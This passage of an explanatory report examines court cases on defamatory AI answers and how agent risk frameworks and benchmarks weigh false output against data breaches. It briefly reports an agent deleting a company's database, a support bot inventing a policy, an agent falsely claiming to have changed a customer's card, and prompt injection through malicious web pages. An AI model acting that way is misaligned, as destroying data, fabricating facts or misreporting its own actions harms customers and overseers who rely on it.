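4. The third party would understand that it is defamatory.
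5. It caused injury.

American law also requires fault. A private person usually has to show at least negligence. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite the name, actual malice does not require ill will.

A court can ask what the reporter and editor of a newspaper article knew, but nobody at Google read the sentence about Wolf River before customers did. Adams notes that when an organisation is sued, the plaintiff must show that the people responsible for the publication had the guilty state of mind. For an AI system, those people may have acted long before the statement, when they designed and tested the model, or after it, when they ignored a complaint.

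Recklessness is hard to apply to AI developers because they know some answers will be false but not which ones. If that general knowledge counted as recklessness, a developer would be at fault for every defamatory hallucination. If the developer had to know about the particular defamatory statement, it would almost never be at fault until somebody complained.

### The Munich judgment

As in the Aesthetify case, a German court doesn't need to find fault when the plaintiff asks only for an order to stop. Munich Regional Court I (2026) granted such an order against Google on 28 May 2026, in case 26 O 869/26.

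The plaintiffs were a Munich publishing house and its subsidiary, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history. On 20 January, somebody searched Google for the name of the publisher's online shop together with "Betrugsmasche" (scam), a word that Google's autocomplete suggested. The search produced an AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google often puts at the top of its results. It began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It listed supposed signs of the scam, including subscription traps and frequent changes of name, and included advice on how to respond. A second search six days later produced a similar text.

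The AI system had apparently confused the publishers with other companies. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning about one of those companies, and the warning did not mention the publishers.

The publishers' lawyer complained to Google by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and pointed to an online form, which the lawyer then used. A search on 10 February still produced much the same claims. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

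German courts treat an ordinary search engine as an indirect contributor to whatever the linked pages contain. It has to act only once it learns of an obvious violation. The Munich judges instead held Google directly responsible, because they regarded the overviews as its own statements. They had three grounds:

1. The overviews used their own words and structure. They answered the question with "Yes", sorted the allegations under headings and gave advice. Google had chosen to offer the AI system, and only Google could influence its algorithms.
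2. The overviews made claims that none of the linked pages made. No page connected the publishers with the dubious companies. The judges gave this ground the most weight.
3. Treating the overviews like search results would leave victims without protection. They could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the claims. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, nobody would be answerable for a falsehood that took some investigation to expose.

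The second and third grounds are strongest when the AI system has invented something. If an overview accurately summarises a false web page, the victim can sue whoever wrote the page. But the judges did not limit their ruling to invented claims. Some of the claims, such as the publisher's failure to unlock digital content that customers had paid for, may have come from customer reviews. Google was still responsible for them because the overview had reworded them.

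Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that people are normally liable for a false statement even if a reader could disprove it with more research. German press law applies this principle to front-page headlines, which many people read without opening the newspaper. The overview made sense on its own and contained no sign that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

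Some evidence supports the judges' view. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the AI startup Oumi, which found that 91% of AI Overviews' answers were correct, but that the linked sources did not support 56% of those correct answers. The absence of a claim from the linked sources is therefore weak evidence that the claim is false. In the Munich case, a reader who followed the first link would have found a real warning about another company. Because the overview claimed that the publisher often changed its name, the reader might have concluded that the two were the same business.

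Because the factual claims were so damaging, Google had to prove them, and anonymous customer reviews were not enough. The publishers lost on two points. They had not disproved the claim that they worked with a particular debt collection agency, and the judges did not think that claim damaging enough to make Google prove it. The judges also found that neither overview accused the publishers of selling subscriptions in a dubious way. This is surprising because the first overview, as reproduced in the judgment, ends by warning of a known scam that sells subscriptions in this way.

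Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it breaks the order. It argued that the original texts no longer appeared, and newer overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. The judges still saw a risk that the claims would return, because Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if they did, and its algorithms might generate them again. Google also has to pay 80% of the court costs. The publishers received no damages.

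The judgment is preliminary. In mid-June, So (2026) reported in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* that Google had told Reuters it planned to appeal and that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors". In early July, UTS still described the appeal as a plan, and nobody has reported a ruling on it since.

Other German courts have ruled similarly. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, cites a Hamburg decision about a chatbot's fabrication and a Frankfurt decision that accepted liability for AI Overviews in principle. The Frankfurt plaintiff, a surgeon, lost because the overview was not false, according to PPC Land (2026). Germany's Federal Court of Justice may first address the question in the Aesthetify case, but that case is about unfair competition and a company's statements about itself, so the ruling might not settle Google's liability for statements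 about others.

### A reader who did not believe it

The leading American decision favoured the AI developer. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit complaint. According to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT answered that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of fraud and embezzlement, though the lawsuit had nothing to do with him. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and Judge Tracie Cason ruled against him in May 2025 without a trial.

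Cason found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken ChatGPT's answer as fact. ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" the journalist that it could be inaccurate, according to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025). The journalist also admitted that he had not believed the answer, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025). Walters conceded that the answer had caused him no actual loss.

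He also lost on fault. He argued that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it hallucinated, but Cason found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman reads her decision as implying that a company that takes steps against hallucinations cannot have acted with actual malice. That rule would be generous to AI providers, since every large one takes some steps.

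*Walters* is a poor test of how courts would treat serious harm. The only known reader of the false summary was a sceptical journalist, so the outcome might have been the same if a human had written it.

### Starbuck against Meta and Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in 2025 because its AI system had falsely linked him to the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They settled about four months later, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. No court decided whether Meta was liable.

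In October 2025 Starbuck sued Google in Delaware over 22 statements by its AI tools, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented conviction for assault. Google replied that he had misused the tools to make them hallucinate and had not named "a single person who was actually misled" (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*).

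On 24 July 2026 Judge Adams refused to dismiss Starbuck's case against Google. At this stage a Delaware judge accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations and decides only whether the plaintiff could possibly win. Starbuck claims, for example, that Google's AI gave false statements about him to 2,843,917 users, a number he got from the AI itself. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a system he accused of constant fabrication. Adams replied that the number could possibly be right, which was enough for now.

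A number that comes from the model would be weak evidence at trial, because a model can fabricate numbers just as it can fabricate a criminal record. The case can now proceed to discovery, where each side must hand over relevant documents. If Google's logs show who received the statements, they could be used to count readers, a figure missing from almost every case of this kind.

### Disclaimers, notice and proof of loss

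| | Munich publishers v. Google | Walters v. OpenAI | Starbuck v. Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome so far | Preliminary order against Google | OpenAI won without a trial | Google's motion to dismiss failed |
| Disclaimers | The option to check links was no defence, and the overview had no warning | Repeated warnings helped OpenAI | Left until after discovery |
| Notice | Google had received complaints; the judges left open whether it needed any | No evidence that OpenAI knew this answer would be false | Earlier complaints may help to prove actual malice |
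| Loss | No proof needed for an order to stop | None, by Walters's own account | Emotional distress was enough to continue |

The courts disagree less about disclaimers than it appears, because they had different evidence. Cason had evidence of what the journalist saw and believed. The text before the Munich judges contained no warning. Adams refused to consider Google's disclaimers because she had no evidence of which users had seen them or how prominent they were.

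A warning can fairly count in the provider's favor if it stops readers from believing a falsehood, because it then protects the person described. But readers can't tell from a notice under every answer which answers are wrong. If about nine answers in ten are right, many readers will sensibly ignore the notice. The person described never agreed to the warning and gains nothing from it when a reader believes a false answer anyway. If general disclaimers defeated every claim, providers could protect themselves without protecting anyone else.

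Notice is a better basis for fault, because a provider that has received a specific complaint can no longer claim it was unaware of the falsehood. Starbuck complained publicly in 2023 and 2024, and wrote to Google twice in the weeks before the first of the 22 statements. Adams had not seen those letters, so it is unclear whether Starbuck identified the same falsehoods in them. If he complained only in general terms, the letters would be much weaker evidence of fault.

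Notice does little for victims who don't know about the falsehood. AI answers also change from one search to the next, so a company that regularly checks its own name could miss a false answer that its customers see.

### What a lost contract is worth

Most harm to a reputation leaves no record of a specific financial loss, but courts can still compensate for it. Delaware law presumes harm from certain kinds of defamatory statements. Tennessee law, which Google wanted applied to Starbuck's case, accepts humiliation or emotional distress as injury. Such an award may be fair, but it doesn't measure how much business the victim lost.

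A lost contract is more specific evidence of harm, because it has a customer, a date and a price. Wolf River alleges that one customer brought up the false lawsuit on 5 March 2025 and cancelled a $150,000 contract, even though the chief executive explained that Google's information was wrong. According to the Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), the case is considerably stronger than earlier ones because Wolf River does not appear to be a public figure and seems to have evidence of financial loss. The customer's stated reason also makes this cancellation better evidence than an unexplained one, such as those Cursor may have suffered.

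Still, the loss from a cancelled contract is the profit the company would have made, not the full price. If Wolf River would have spent $120,000 on panels and labour for that $150,000 job, the cancellation would cost it $30,000. The court would also have to decide whether the customer would have cancelled anyway, for reasons unrelated to Google's overview. However, a list of cancelled contracts leaves out people who read the overview and never contacted the company.

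Wolf River's total claims are much larger. In March 2025, its lawyers put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million, equivalent to more than 800 cancelled contracts at $30,000 each. In June, they estimated damages of $110 million to $210 million. The later estimate may cover more years and more kinds of harm, but no court has tested either figure.

The $24.7 million claim has already affected which court will hear the case. Google wanted to move it from Minnesota's courts to a federal court, which can hear such disputes if more than $75,000 is at stake. It had 30 days to do so from when it learned that the case qualified. In January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan ruled that the letter claiming $24.7 million had started that period in March 2025, so Google's request in June was too late. He needed to consider only what Wolf River had claimed, and did not decide whether it had lost that much or anything at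 all. He sent the case back to the state court, and nobody has reported a ruling on liability since.

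## How do agent risk assessments rank false answers against breaches?

Before an organisation puts an agent to use, somebody lists what could go wrong, scores each item and decides what to fix first. This assessment should catch false statements before they do harm and reach the courts. The best-known frameworks have no rule that ranks false answers below breaches, but several of the scales and tests cover exposed data more fully than lost trust, so a chatbot that only answers questions can easily be rated low risk.

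### What the frameworks name

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a 2024 profile that lists 12 generative AI risks alphabetically, without severity scores, so it doesn't rank false answers against breaches. One risk is "confabulation", NIST's word for false content that a system states confidently. Information security and data privacy are separate entries. NIST's general AI framework of 2023 lists damage to an organisation's reputation alongside losses from security breaches in its examples of harm, and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept.

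NIST began its 2026 work on agents in January, when its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for advice on securing them. The request covered attacks, as well as agents that threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability by pursuing the wrong goal without being attacked. That would include the agent that deleted PocketOS's database, but not Cursor's invented device rule, which threatened none of the three.

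OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, comes closest to ranking false answers against breaches. Its 2025 top ten for language model applications places disclosure of sensitive information second and misinformation ninth. The misinformation entry lists reputational damage as a consequence and gives Air Canada as an example. But the order reflects the contributors' view of the whole field, and an airline with a public chatbot could reasonably reverse it.

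OWASP's separate top ten for agentic applications, released in December 2025, has no entry for misinformation. It mentions hallucination only as one possible trigger of a "cascading failure", in which a fault spreads from agent to agent. OWASP meant the two lists to complement each other, but a company that switches to the second when it upgrades its chatbot to an agent would lose the misinformation entry, which best fits a false refund rule.

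ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the US non-profit MITRE, lists reputational harm as something an attacker can cause, alongside financial harm and harm to users. It lists hallucinations as something an attacker can exploit. For example, if a coding assistant keeps recommending a software package that doesn't exist, an attacker can publish malware under that name. Because ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks, a company that used it as its only checklist would have no category for a false answer that involved no attacker.

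The AI governance framework from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, treats reputational harm as a separate risk and includes inaccurate output among its causes. Its entry, *Reputational Risk*, argues that a flaw in a traditional system might affect one customer, while the same flaw in an AI system could reach thousands. But a wrong fee on an ordinary website also reaches every visitor. The contrast works better with an employee, who can mislead only one caller at a time.

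AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents, launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also arranges insurance for them. Its reliability section, which is separate from its security section, requires companies to prevent hallucinations and have outsiders test for them at least every three months. Excellent security can't make up for failing a hallucination requirement. False answers therefore count for more under AIUC-1 than under the other frameworks, although the company behind the standard benefits when businesses worry about more kinds of risk.

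| Framework | Is false output a named risk? | Reputational harm | Severity scoring | Rule that ranks false output against breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST generative AI profile, 2024 | Yes, as confabulation | A consequence | None | None |
| NIST request on agent security, 2026 | No | Not a separate topic | None | None, but the scope is security |
| OWASP, language models, 2025 | Yes, ninth of ten | A consequence | None, only an order | The order, loosely |
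| OWASP, agentic applications, 2025 | No, only as a trigger of cascading failures | A consequence | None, only an order | None for false output |
| MITRE ATLAS | Only as something to exploit | An effect of an attack | None | None |
| FINOS | Yes | A risk in its own right | None in the reputational entry | None |
| AIUC-1, 2025 | Yes, under reliability | Part of the aim of its safety section | Requirements to meet, no common scale | None |

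### How a refund chatbot would score

Some newer frameworks give scores. They could be applied, for example, to a hypothetical airline chatbot that reads the public fares pages and answers customers' questions but can't see bookings or issue refunds.

*Recursive Governance* (2026), a proposal for measuring the risk of agents in finance, uses a single impact score from 1 to 10. The score measures the greatest financial or operational harm that an output could cause, whether the output results from the agent's mistake or an attack. This is sensible because a customer who loses $650 is out the same amount in either case.

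The benchmarks on that scale are less suitable for a chatbot. An agent that only retrieves information, with no action afterwards, scores 1. An agent whose recommendations go to a person with the authority to make important decisions scores 5, and one that can write directly to a trading system without human confirmation scores 10. Taken literally, these benchmarks give the airline's chatbot a 1, even though Jake Moffatt bought two tickets after reading one of its answers. An assessor could count the customer's purchase as the action that follows, but the benchmarks don't make that obvious.

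*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) places an agent in a low, medium or high tier on each of 12 dimensions. The airline's chatbot would be in the high tier for "blast radius", the scale of potential harm, because it faces the public. At least three other dimensions measure data exposure: how sensitive the data are, whether the agent can combine information across sessions, and the routes by which data can leave. A bot that reads only public pages would be in the low tier for data sensitivity and probably for the other two. If an assessor added up the tiers, these low scores could offset the high score for blast radius, the one dimension that captures the reach of a false answer.

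A security risk can also score lower than a risk from what an agent writes, if the agent has little to protect. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), another framework for governing agents, rates the impact and likelihood of each risk from 1 to 5. In one of its example assessments, unauthorised privilege escalation gets 1 for both because the agent has no restricted resources to reach, while reproducing copyrighted text gets 3 for impact and 2 for likelihood.

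The same framework gives an impact of 4 to prompt injection through malicious websites, in which an attacker hides instructions in a page that the agent reads, partly because of the reputational loss to the company. The reputational part of the score should be the same when no attacker is involved. If a bot tells customers that their tickets are worthless, the headlines will be bad whether or not somebody tricked it.

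Experts who rate risks to society as a whole consider false information nearly as severe as attacks. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI specialists to rate 24 risks over the next five years, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Assuming organisations and governments carried on as usual, the specialists gave false information that AI systems spread inadvertently an average severity of 3.44, the fifth highest. Weapons and cyberattacks that people carry out with AI scored barely higher, at 3.49. Security vulnerabilities in AI systems themselves, which are closer to the breaches discussed here, were not in the top five.

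The gap was wider for the worst outcomes. The experts gave false information a 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, compared with 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. The uncertainty ranges overlap, though. Experts also rated only the risks they knew about, so the two figures come from partly different groups, and they may have been more worried than most about their own subjects.

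These results don't show how an airline should rank its own risks. The study's scale treats any financial loss below $10,000 as negligible, which would include every customer's loss described so far except Wolf River's cancelled contracts. The scale defines severity in ten areas of harm, including privacy, which has thresholds for the number of people whose data are exposed. It has no area for a company's reputation, so an expert who wanted to count lost customers would have had to convert them into money first.

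### Ten harms side by side

*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, has a more even-handed list. It describes a model that checks the full record of an agent's run for unsafe behavior. The model gives each unsafe run three labels, for where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm followed.

The paper criticises earlier lists for putting "prompt injection" next to "unauthorized access", since prompt injection is a source of risk and unauthorized access is a harm that can result from it. Its separation of causes from harms would also suit the PocketOS and Medicare incidents.

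AgentDoG lists ten types of harm, including privacy, security, financial, reputational and functional harm, but does not rank them or rate their severity. Reputational harm covers damage to the reputation, trustworthiness or relationships of a person or organisation. Functional harm applies only when no other type fits. It covers cases where an agent does its job badly and so wastes resources, causes missed opportunities or leads somebody to a wrong conclusion.

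The original test set, called ATBench, contains 500 simulated runs, of which 250 are unsafe. AgentDoG describes the unsafe runs as balanced across the types of source, failure and harm, apart from minor deviations. If the balance were exact, they would divide roughly like this:

| Label | Closest to a breach | Closest to a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk (8 types, about 31 runs each) | Six types involve an attack or tampering: about 190 runs | Two types need no attacker: about 60 runs |
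| How the agent failed (14 types, about 18 runs each) | Unauthorised disclosure of information: about 18 runs | Inaccurate, misleading or unverified information: about 18 runs |
| Harm (10 types, 25 runs each) | Privacy and security: about 50 runs | Reputational, functional and financial: about 75 runs |

The runs appear balanced across harms, with as many for false information as for unauthorised disclosure, though several other failures, such as running untrusted code, also concern security. About three quarters of the unsafe runs probably start with an attacker, a malicious user or a corrupted tool, so many of the runs that end in reputational or financial harm must begin as attacks. A test set can therefore label lost reputation separately and still provide little evidence about the errors agents make on their own.

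Equal numbers also don't mean that the harms are equally common or serious. The researchers balanced the types so that each would be tested, and all the runs are synthetic.

Each unsafe run has only one harm label, which hides some of the damage to reputations. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), an enlarged version with 1,000 runs, gives an example in which an agent checks a biotech company for regulatory news. The agent finds a planted note about a possible review by the US drug regulator and emails investors an alert without verifying it. This example is labelled as harm to society and the information environment. The company's reputation would suffer too, much as Wolf River's did when Google invented a lawsuit against it, but a count of reputational cases would miss it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a single label can omit other valid readings.

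AI models are also poor at recognising the less concrete harms. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 caught 87% of the unsafe runs in the larger set but named the right harm in only 30% of them. A small model trained for the task scored 41%, while human annotators matched the final labels 85% of the time. For functional harm, none of the four models examined in detail reached 30%, although some did well on privacy, financial and security harm. A company that used such a model to sort its incidents would probably learn of most of them, but it could undercount the cases where an agent had only wasted a customer's time. Models released since may do better.

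Later versions adapt the list to particular agents. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers OpenClaw, an agent that can act through messaging services and other accounts, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It puts more emphasis on reputational harm for both, and for OpenClaw it adds harm to compliance, legal duties and record-keeping. According to *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), the OpenClaw test set contains 500 runs, 296 of them unsafe, and the Codex set contains 500, 250 of them unsafe. The emphasis on reputation affects which situations the tests cover, but it doesn't make a reputational failure count for more than a leak.

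### What testers look for

There seems to be no public list of the tests assessors ran on an agent already in use, divided into tests for unauthorised access and tests for false statements. Such a list would be the clearest evidence of how assessors rank the two harms. Certified companies may have one in their audit reports, which customers can sometimes see but outsiders usually can't.

Singapore's AI safety institute and its South Korean counterpart ran a joint test devoted entirely to data leakage, and scored capability and safety separately (Singapore AISI, 2026). Separate scores are useful because an agent that fails at its task may look safe simply because it leaked nothing, and an agent that does the task well may still send private information to the wrong people.

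Because the test scores capability and safety separately, an agent that misstates a refund rule without revealing any data would presumably lose marks for capability and none for safety. That is reasonable in a test about data leakage, but it becomes a problem if a company takes "safe" to mean "safe to put in front of customers".

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) write that evaluations of agent safety have focused mainly on outside risks, although agents can also go wrong under ordinary conditions. Their test set, HINTBench, has 629 records of agents working with no attack involved, 523 of them risky. The records average 33 steps, long enough for an early mistake to go unnoticed and cause trouble later. These records are better evidence about agents like the one that deleted PocketOS's database than about chatbots that give one wrong answer.

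### Should security come first?

One good reason to rank breaches above false answers is that attackers adapt. Suppose one phrasing in a million makes an agent reveal another customer's record. Ordinary customers would almost never type it, but an attacker can try thousands of phrasings automatically and then reuse the one that works. An equally rare wrong answer about refunds doesn't become more common this way, because customers aren't trying to trigger it. The error rate in last month's chats therefore predicts next month's false answers fairly well, unless the model or the questions change, but it is a poor guide to attacks.

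This is a strong argument for testing security differently, with people who are trying to break in. It is a weaker argument for giving security more weight, because it concerns how likely and how predictable a loss is, not how large it is. A company could reasonably spend more effort looking for security holes and still rate a false statement about refunds as the more expensive failure.

Another reason is that exposure often can't be undone. Once somebody has copied a customer's medical history, no apology or payment makes it private again, whereas an airline can correct a false answer and pay the refund. But a company can replace a stolen password in minutes, and Wolf River says it lost the $150,000 contract even though it could explain to the customer that Google was wrong. It would be better to score how reversible each harm is than to assume that only breaches are permanent.

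Compulsory breach notices also push companies to focus on security, because they bring regulators, lawyers and publicity. These consequences hurt the company, so they belong in its own assessment, but they don't determine whether a breach or a false answer is worse for customers. If anything, the assessment should do more to protect customers who never learn that an answer was false, because nobody will notify them.

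The main reply is that errors need no adversary. A breach requires someone to exploit a weakness, or an agent that gets past a barrier by itself. A chatbot with an outdated fares page will mislead customers every day until somebody updates the page. Small agents with few secrets may never attract a capable attacker, but they still answer customers' questions and can get them wrong.

Frequency doesn't determine the right ranking either, because many false answers do no harm when nobody relies on them, and one large breach can affect more people than years of wrong answers. The right order depends mostly on what the agent can access. Ranking breaches first is a sensible default for an agent that handles medical records or can move money. For a chatbot that reads public pages and answers questions about refunds, false answers should probably rank first, because it has little to leak and most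 of the harm it can do comes from what it tells people.

### Treating false output as a security problem

Some security companies would avoid ranking false answers against breaches by treating what an AI system says as part of security. Palo Alto Networks' *Prevent Your AI from Becoming a Brand Liability* (2026) proposes that companies treat AI output as a "security-controlled asset" and test it continuously. The article recommends a product that Palo Alto Networks sells for this testing.

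Treating false output as a security matter has some merit, because people with power would then have to deal with it. Security teams often have budgets, monitoring tools and the authority to delay a launch, which the staff who look after a chatbot's accuracy may lack.

But the proposal is mainly about manipulation. In the examples from Palo Alto Networks, testers manipulated AI systems into admitting to invented misconduct, defending a discriminatory hiring practice or recommending a competitor. Under the proposal, companies would ask what their AI could say "under adversarial conditions". That would have helped the Chevrolet dealer whose chatbot offered a Tahoe for one dollar. But Cursor's customer only asked why he kept getting logged out, and a test that looks only for manipulation could easily have missed the invented answer. A company that wanted to prevent both kinds of error would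 also have to ask its bot ordinary questions and compare the answers with its actual policies. That work requires knowledge of company rules, such as those on refunds, more than skill at attacking a model.

*AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026) recommends a broader measure, "trust impact scores" based on features such as an agent's autonomy, its memory and the tools it can use. The scores would reflect how failures affect users' confidence, the integrity of systems and trust in institutions. They would include lost trust from the start, unlike the frameworks that mention reputation only as a consequence of attacks. Microsoft funded the work, and Saadé manages an AI security product at Cisco, so this proposal also has commercial interests behind it.

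A single trust score could still mislead, because an agent that can leak customer records might get the same total as one that invents policies. A manager who saw only that total could easily buy the wrong remedy.

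## Can both kinds of harm be put on one scale?

Money is the obvious common scale for false answers and breaches because a manager can compare a loss of $60,000 a year with the price of preventing it. A trust score is harder to act on. The arithmetic is simple, but some of the inputs are guesses, and a guess can determine which harm looks worse.

### Expected loss and the FAIR method

Expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by the loss if it happens, summed over the possible events. If a company has a 2% chance of losing $1 million this year and a 10% chance of losing $50,000, its expected loss is $20,000 + $5,000 = $25,000. For something that happens many times a year, such as a false answer, the expected number of events replaces the probability.

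A common way to organise such estimates is FAIR, short for Factor Analysis of Information Risk. *Modelling cyber risk*, an article about banks, calls it their most commonly used approach to quantifying cyber threats. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, one of the method's standard texts, sorts a company's losses into six forms. They might apply to a false answer and a breach as follows:

| Form of loss | False answer about refunds | Theft of customer records |
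|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Staff take over while the bot is offline | Sales stop while systems are down |
| Response | Time spent on complaints and corrections | Investigators, lawyers and notices |
| Replacement | A new bot, if the old one is beyond repair | New or rebuilt systems |
| Fines and judgments | A tribunal award | Fines and settlements |
| Reputation | Customers leave or stay away | Customers leave or stay away |
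| Competitive advantage | Usually none | Rivals learn the company's plans |

FAIR also separates primary losses, which follow directly from the event, from secondary losses, which arise when customers, regulators or others react to it. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) notes that secondary losses are less certain but often larger. Most of a company's losses from a false answer are secondary. Air Canada, for example, lost nothing when its chatbot misstated the refund rule, and had to pay only because Jake Moffatt took the dispute to a tribunal.

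FAIR comes from information security, but it does not require an attacker. The FAIR Institute counts technology among the possible causes of a loss and includes accidents as well as deliberate acts. FAIR is still an awkward fit for false answers, because under The Open Group's definitions, a loss begins when something breaches or impairs an information asset, and a false answer may do neither. An analyst would have to treat the bot's answers as the asset. However, *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) calls FAIR ideal for hallucinations.

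A bigger limitation is that FAIR counts only the company's losses. The Open Group points out that outsiders have to detect an event before they can react to it. Suppose a bot tells a grieving passenger that no bereavement fare exists, and the passenger pays full price and never finds out about the error. The airline's analysis would show no loss, even though the passenger lost several hundred dollars.

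### Where the error rate could come from

To estimate its expected loss from false answers, a company first needs an error rate, which people can measure by checking a sample of real conversations. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, describe such checks at the company T-Tech, whose agent answers questions about a scheme that rewards customers for referring friends. They report four error rates for the same agent:

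| Rate | What counted as an error | Which conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | A factual claim without support in the company's documents or records | Answers in 800 live conversations |
| 0.7% | A critical error, in an expert's judgment | 722 segments of live conversations |
| 8.6% | An unsupported or distorted claim or a broken answering rule, in an AI model's judgment | Text answers to 500 past requests that the old bot had passed to staff |
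| 9.3% | Any error in the advice, in an expert's judgment | A sample of live conversations |

The critical errors are probably the most relevant to expected loss, although an error can be critical without being a falsehood. But the 0.7% rate is based on only about five of 722 segments, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 1.6%. For a company with a million conversations a year, that range is 3,000 to 16,000 critical errors.

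Estimating how often rare errors happen takes a lot of checking. If the true rate is 0.2%, a company has to check about 7,700 conversations to be reasonably sure that its estimate will fall between 0.1% and 0.3%. At five minutes each, that takes about 640 hours.

Some agents do much worse. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a field test of a Korean financial chatbot in which assessors flagged 960 of 2,265 answers as errors of some kind. Experts inspected 434 of the 960 and confirmed 224 as hallucinations. If the same share holds for the rest, about 21.9% of all answers were hallucinations. A few of these were wrongful refusals to answer, which might annoy customers but wouldn't mislead them about the rules.

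A company can also use AI to do the checking. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe how Keeta, Meituan's food delivery business, inspects its support agent's conversations around the clock. An outside AI model ranks them by how suspicious they look. It then analyses the most suspicious ones, plus some that look borderline or ordinary, and a separate review must confirm each failure. Dividing confirmed failures by total conversations probably underestimates the failure rate, because failures in conversations that the system never analysed in depth aren't counted. Jiang and colleagues report a rate of 1.97% for their own model and 4.60% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but those figures come from a fixed set of simulated conversations.

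A company that has not checked its own conversations might use a public benchmark. The best known for customer service is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). One AI model plays a customer who wants, for example, to change a flight, and the agent has to help while following the company's rules. A program then compares the final state of the company's database with the correct one. In 2024, leading models completed fewer than half of the tasks.

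Scores have risen a lot since then. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a Japanese version. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 90.7% of the airline tasks, 84.5% of the retail tasks and 99.4% of the telecom tasks. On the English original, with corrected scoring, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 87.3%, 81.3% and 85.1%. Models released since may do better. A newer set of banking tasks is much harder because the agent has to find the bank's rules itself. In July 2026, *Learning on the Job* (2026) put the leading published results at around 25%, rising to about 40% when the agent was given the necessary documents in advance.

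A 25% success rate on τ-bench does not show how often the agent gave false information. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists incorrect information as only one way to fail, alongside broken rules, unfinished transactions and misunderstood requests. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), an agent passes if the database is right and its messages contain the required information, so it could presumably invent a refund rule and still pass.

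Some newer tests examine what the agent says as well as what it does. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader that catches an agent that falsely claims to have changed a customer's bank card. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, found at least one policy violation in 61% of conversations, but that figure combines invented policies with actions the customer never authorised.

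The benchmarks also have faults. Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of τ-bench's airline and retail tasks were invalid, for example because the customer's instructions didn't specify which of several payment cards to use. The scoring also left out some attempts in which the agent gave no answer, which raised one small model's airline score from 28.7% to 93.3%.

Simulated customers may also ask easier questions than real ones. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) found more hallucinations in conversations with people, who tended to ask for specific details that the assistant did not have, than in conversations with simulated users. The people judged their own conversations while outside annotators judged the simulated ones, which may account for part of the difference. But benchmark designers choose difficult tasks, while many real customers only want to know where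 their parcel is. A benchmark score could therefore overstate or understate how often an agent will fail at a given company, so it is more useful for choosing a model than for predicting losses.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a company's support agent holds 1,000,000 conversations a year. (All figures here are invented.) The agent says something false that matters to the customer in 2,000 of them, or 0.2%. One in ten of those customers relies on the answer and loses $200, and one in five of those who lose money claims it back from the company. Another 60 customers leave who would otherwise have stayed, and each would have brought in $500 of profit. There is also a 5% chance each year that a false answer becomes a public scandal, which would cost $2.5 million.

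Each year, the company also has a 1% chance of a breach that costs $5 million and a 0.1% chance of one that costs $100 million.

| Loss to the company | Calculation | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 2,000 × 1/10 × 1/5 × $200 | $8,000 |
| Customers who leave | 60 × $500 | $30,000 |
| Scandal | 5% × $2.5 million | $125,000 |
| **All false answers** | | **$163,000** |
| Smaller breach | 1% × $5 million | $50,000 |
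| Larger breach | 0.1% × $100 million | $100,000 |
| **All breaches** | | **$150,000** |

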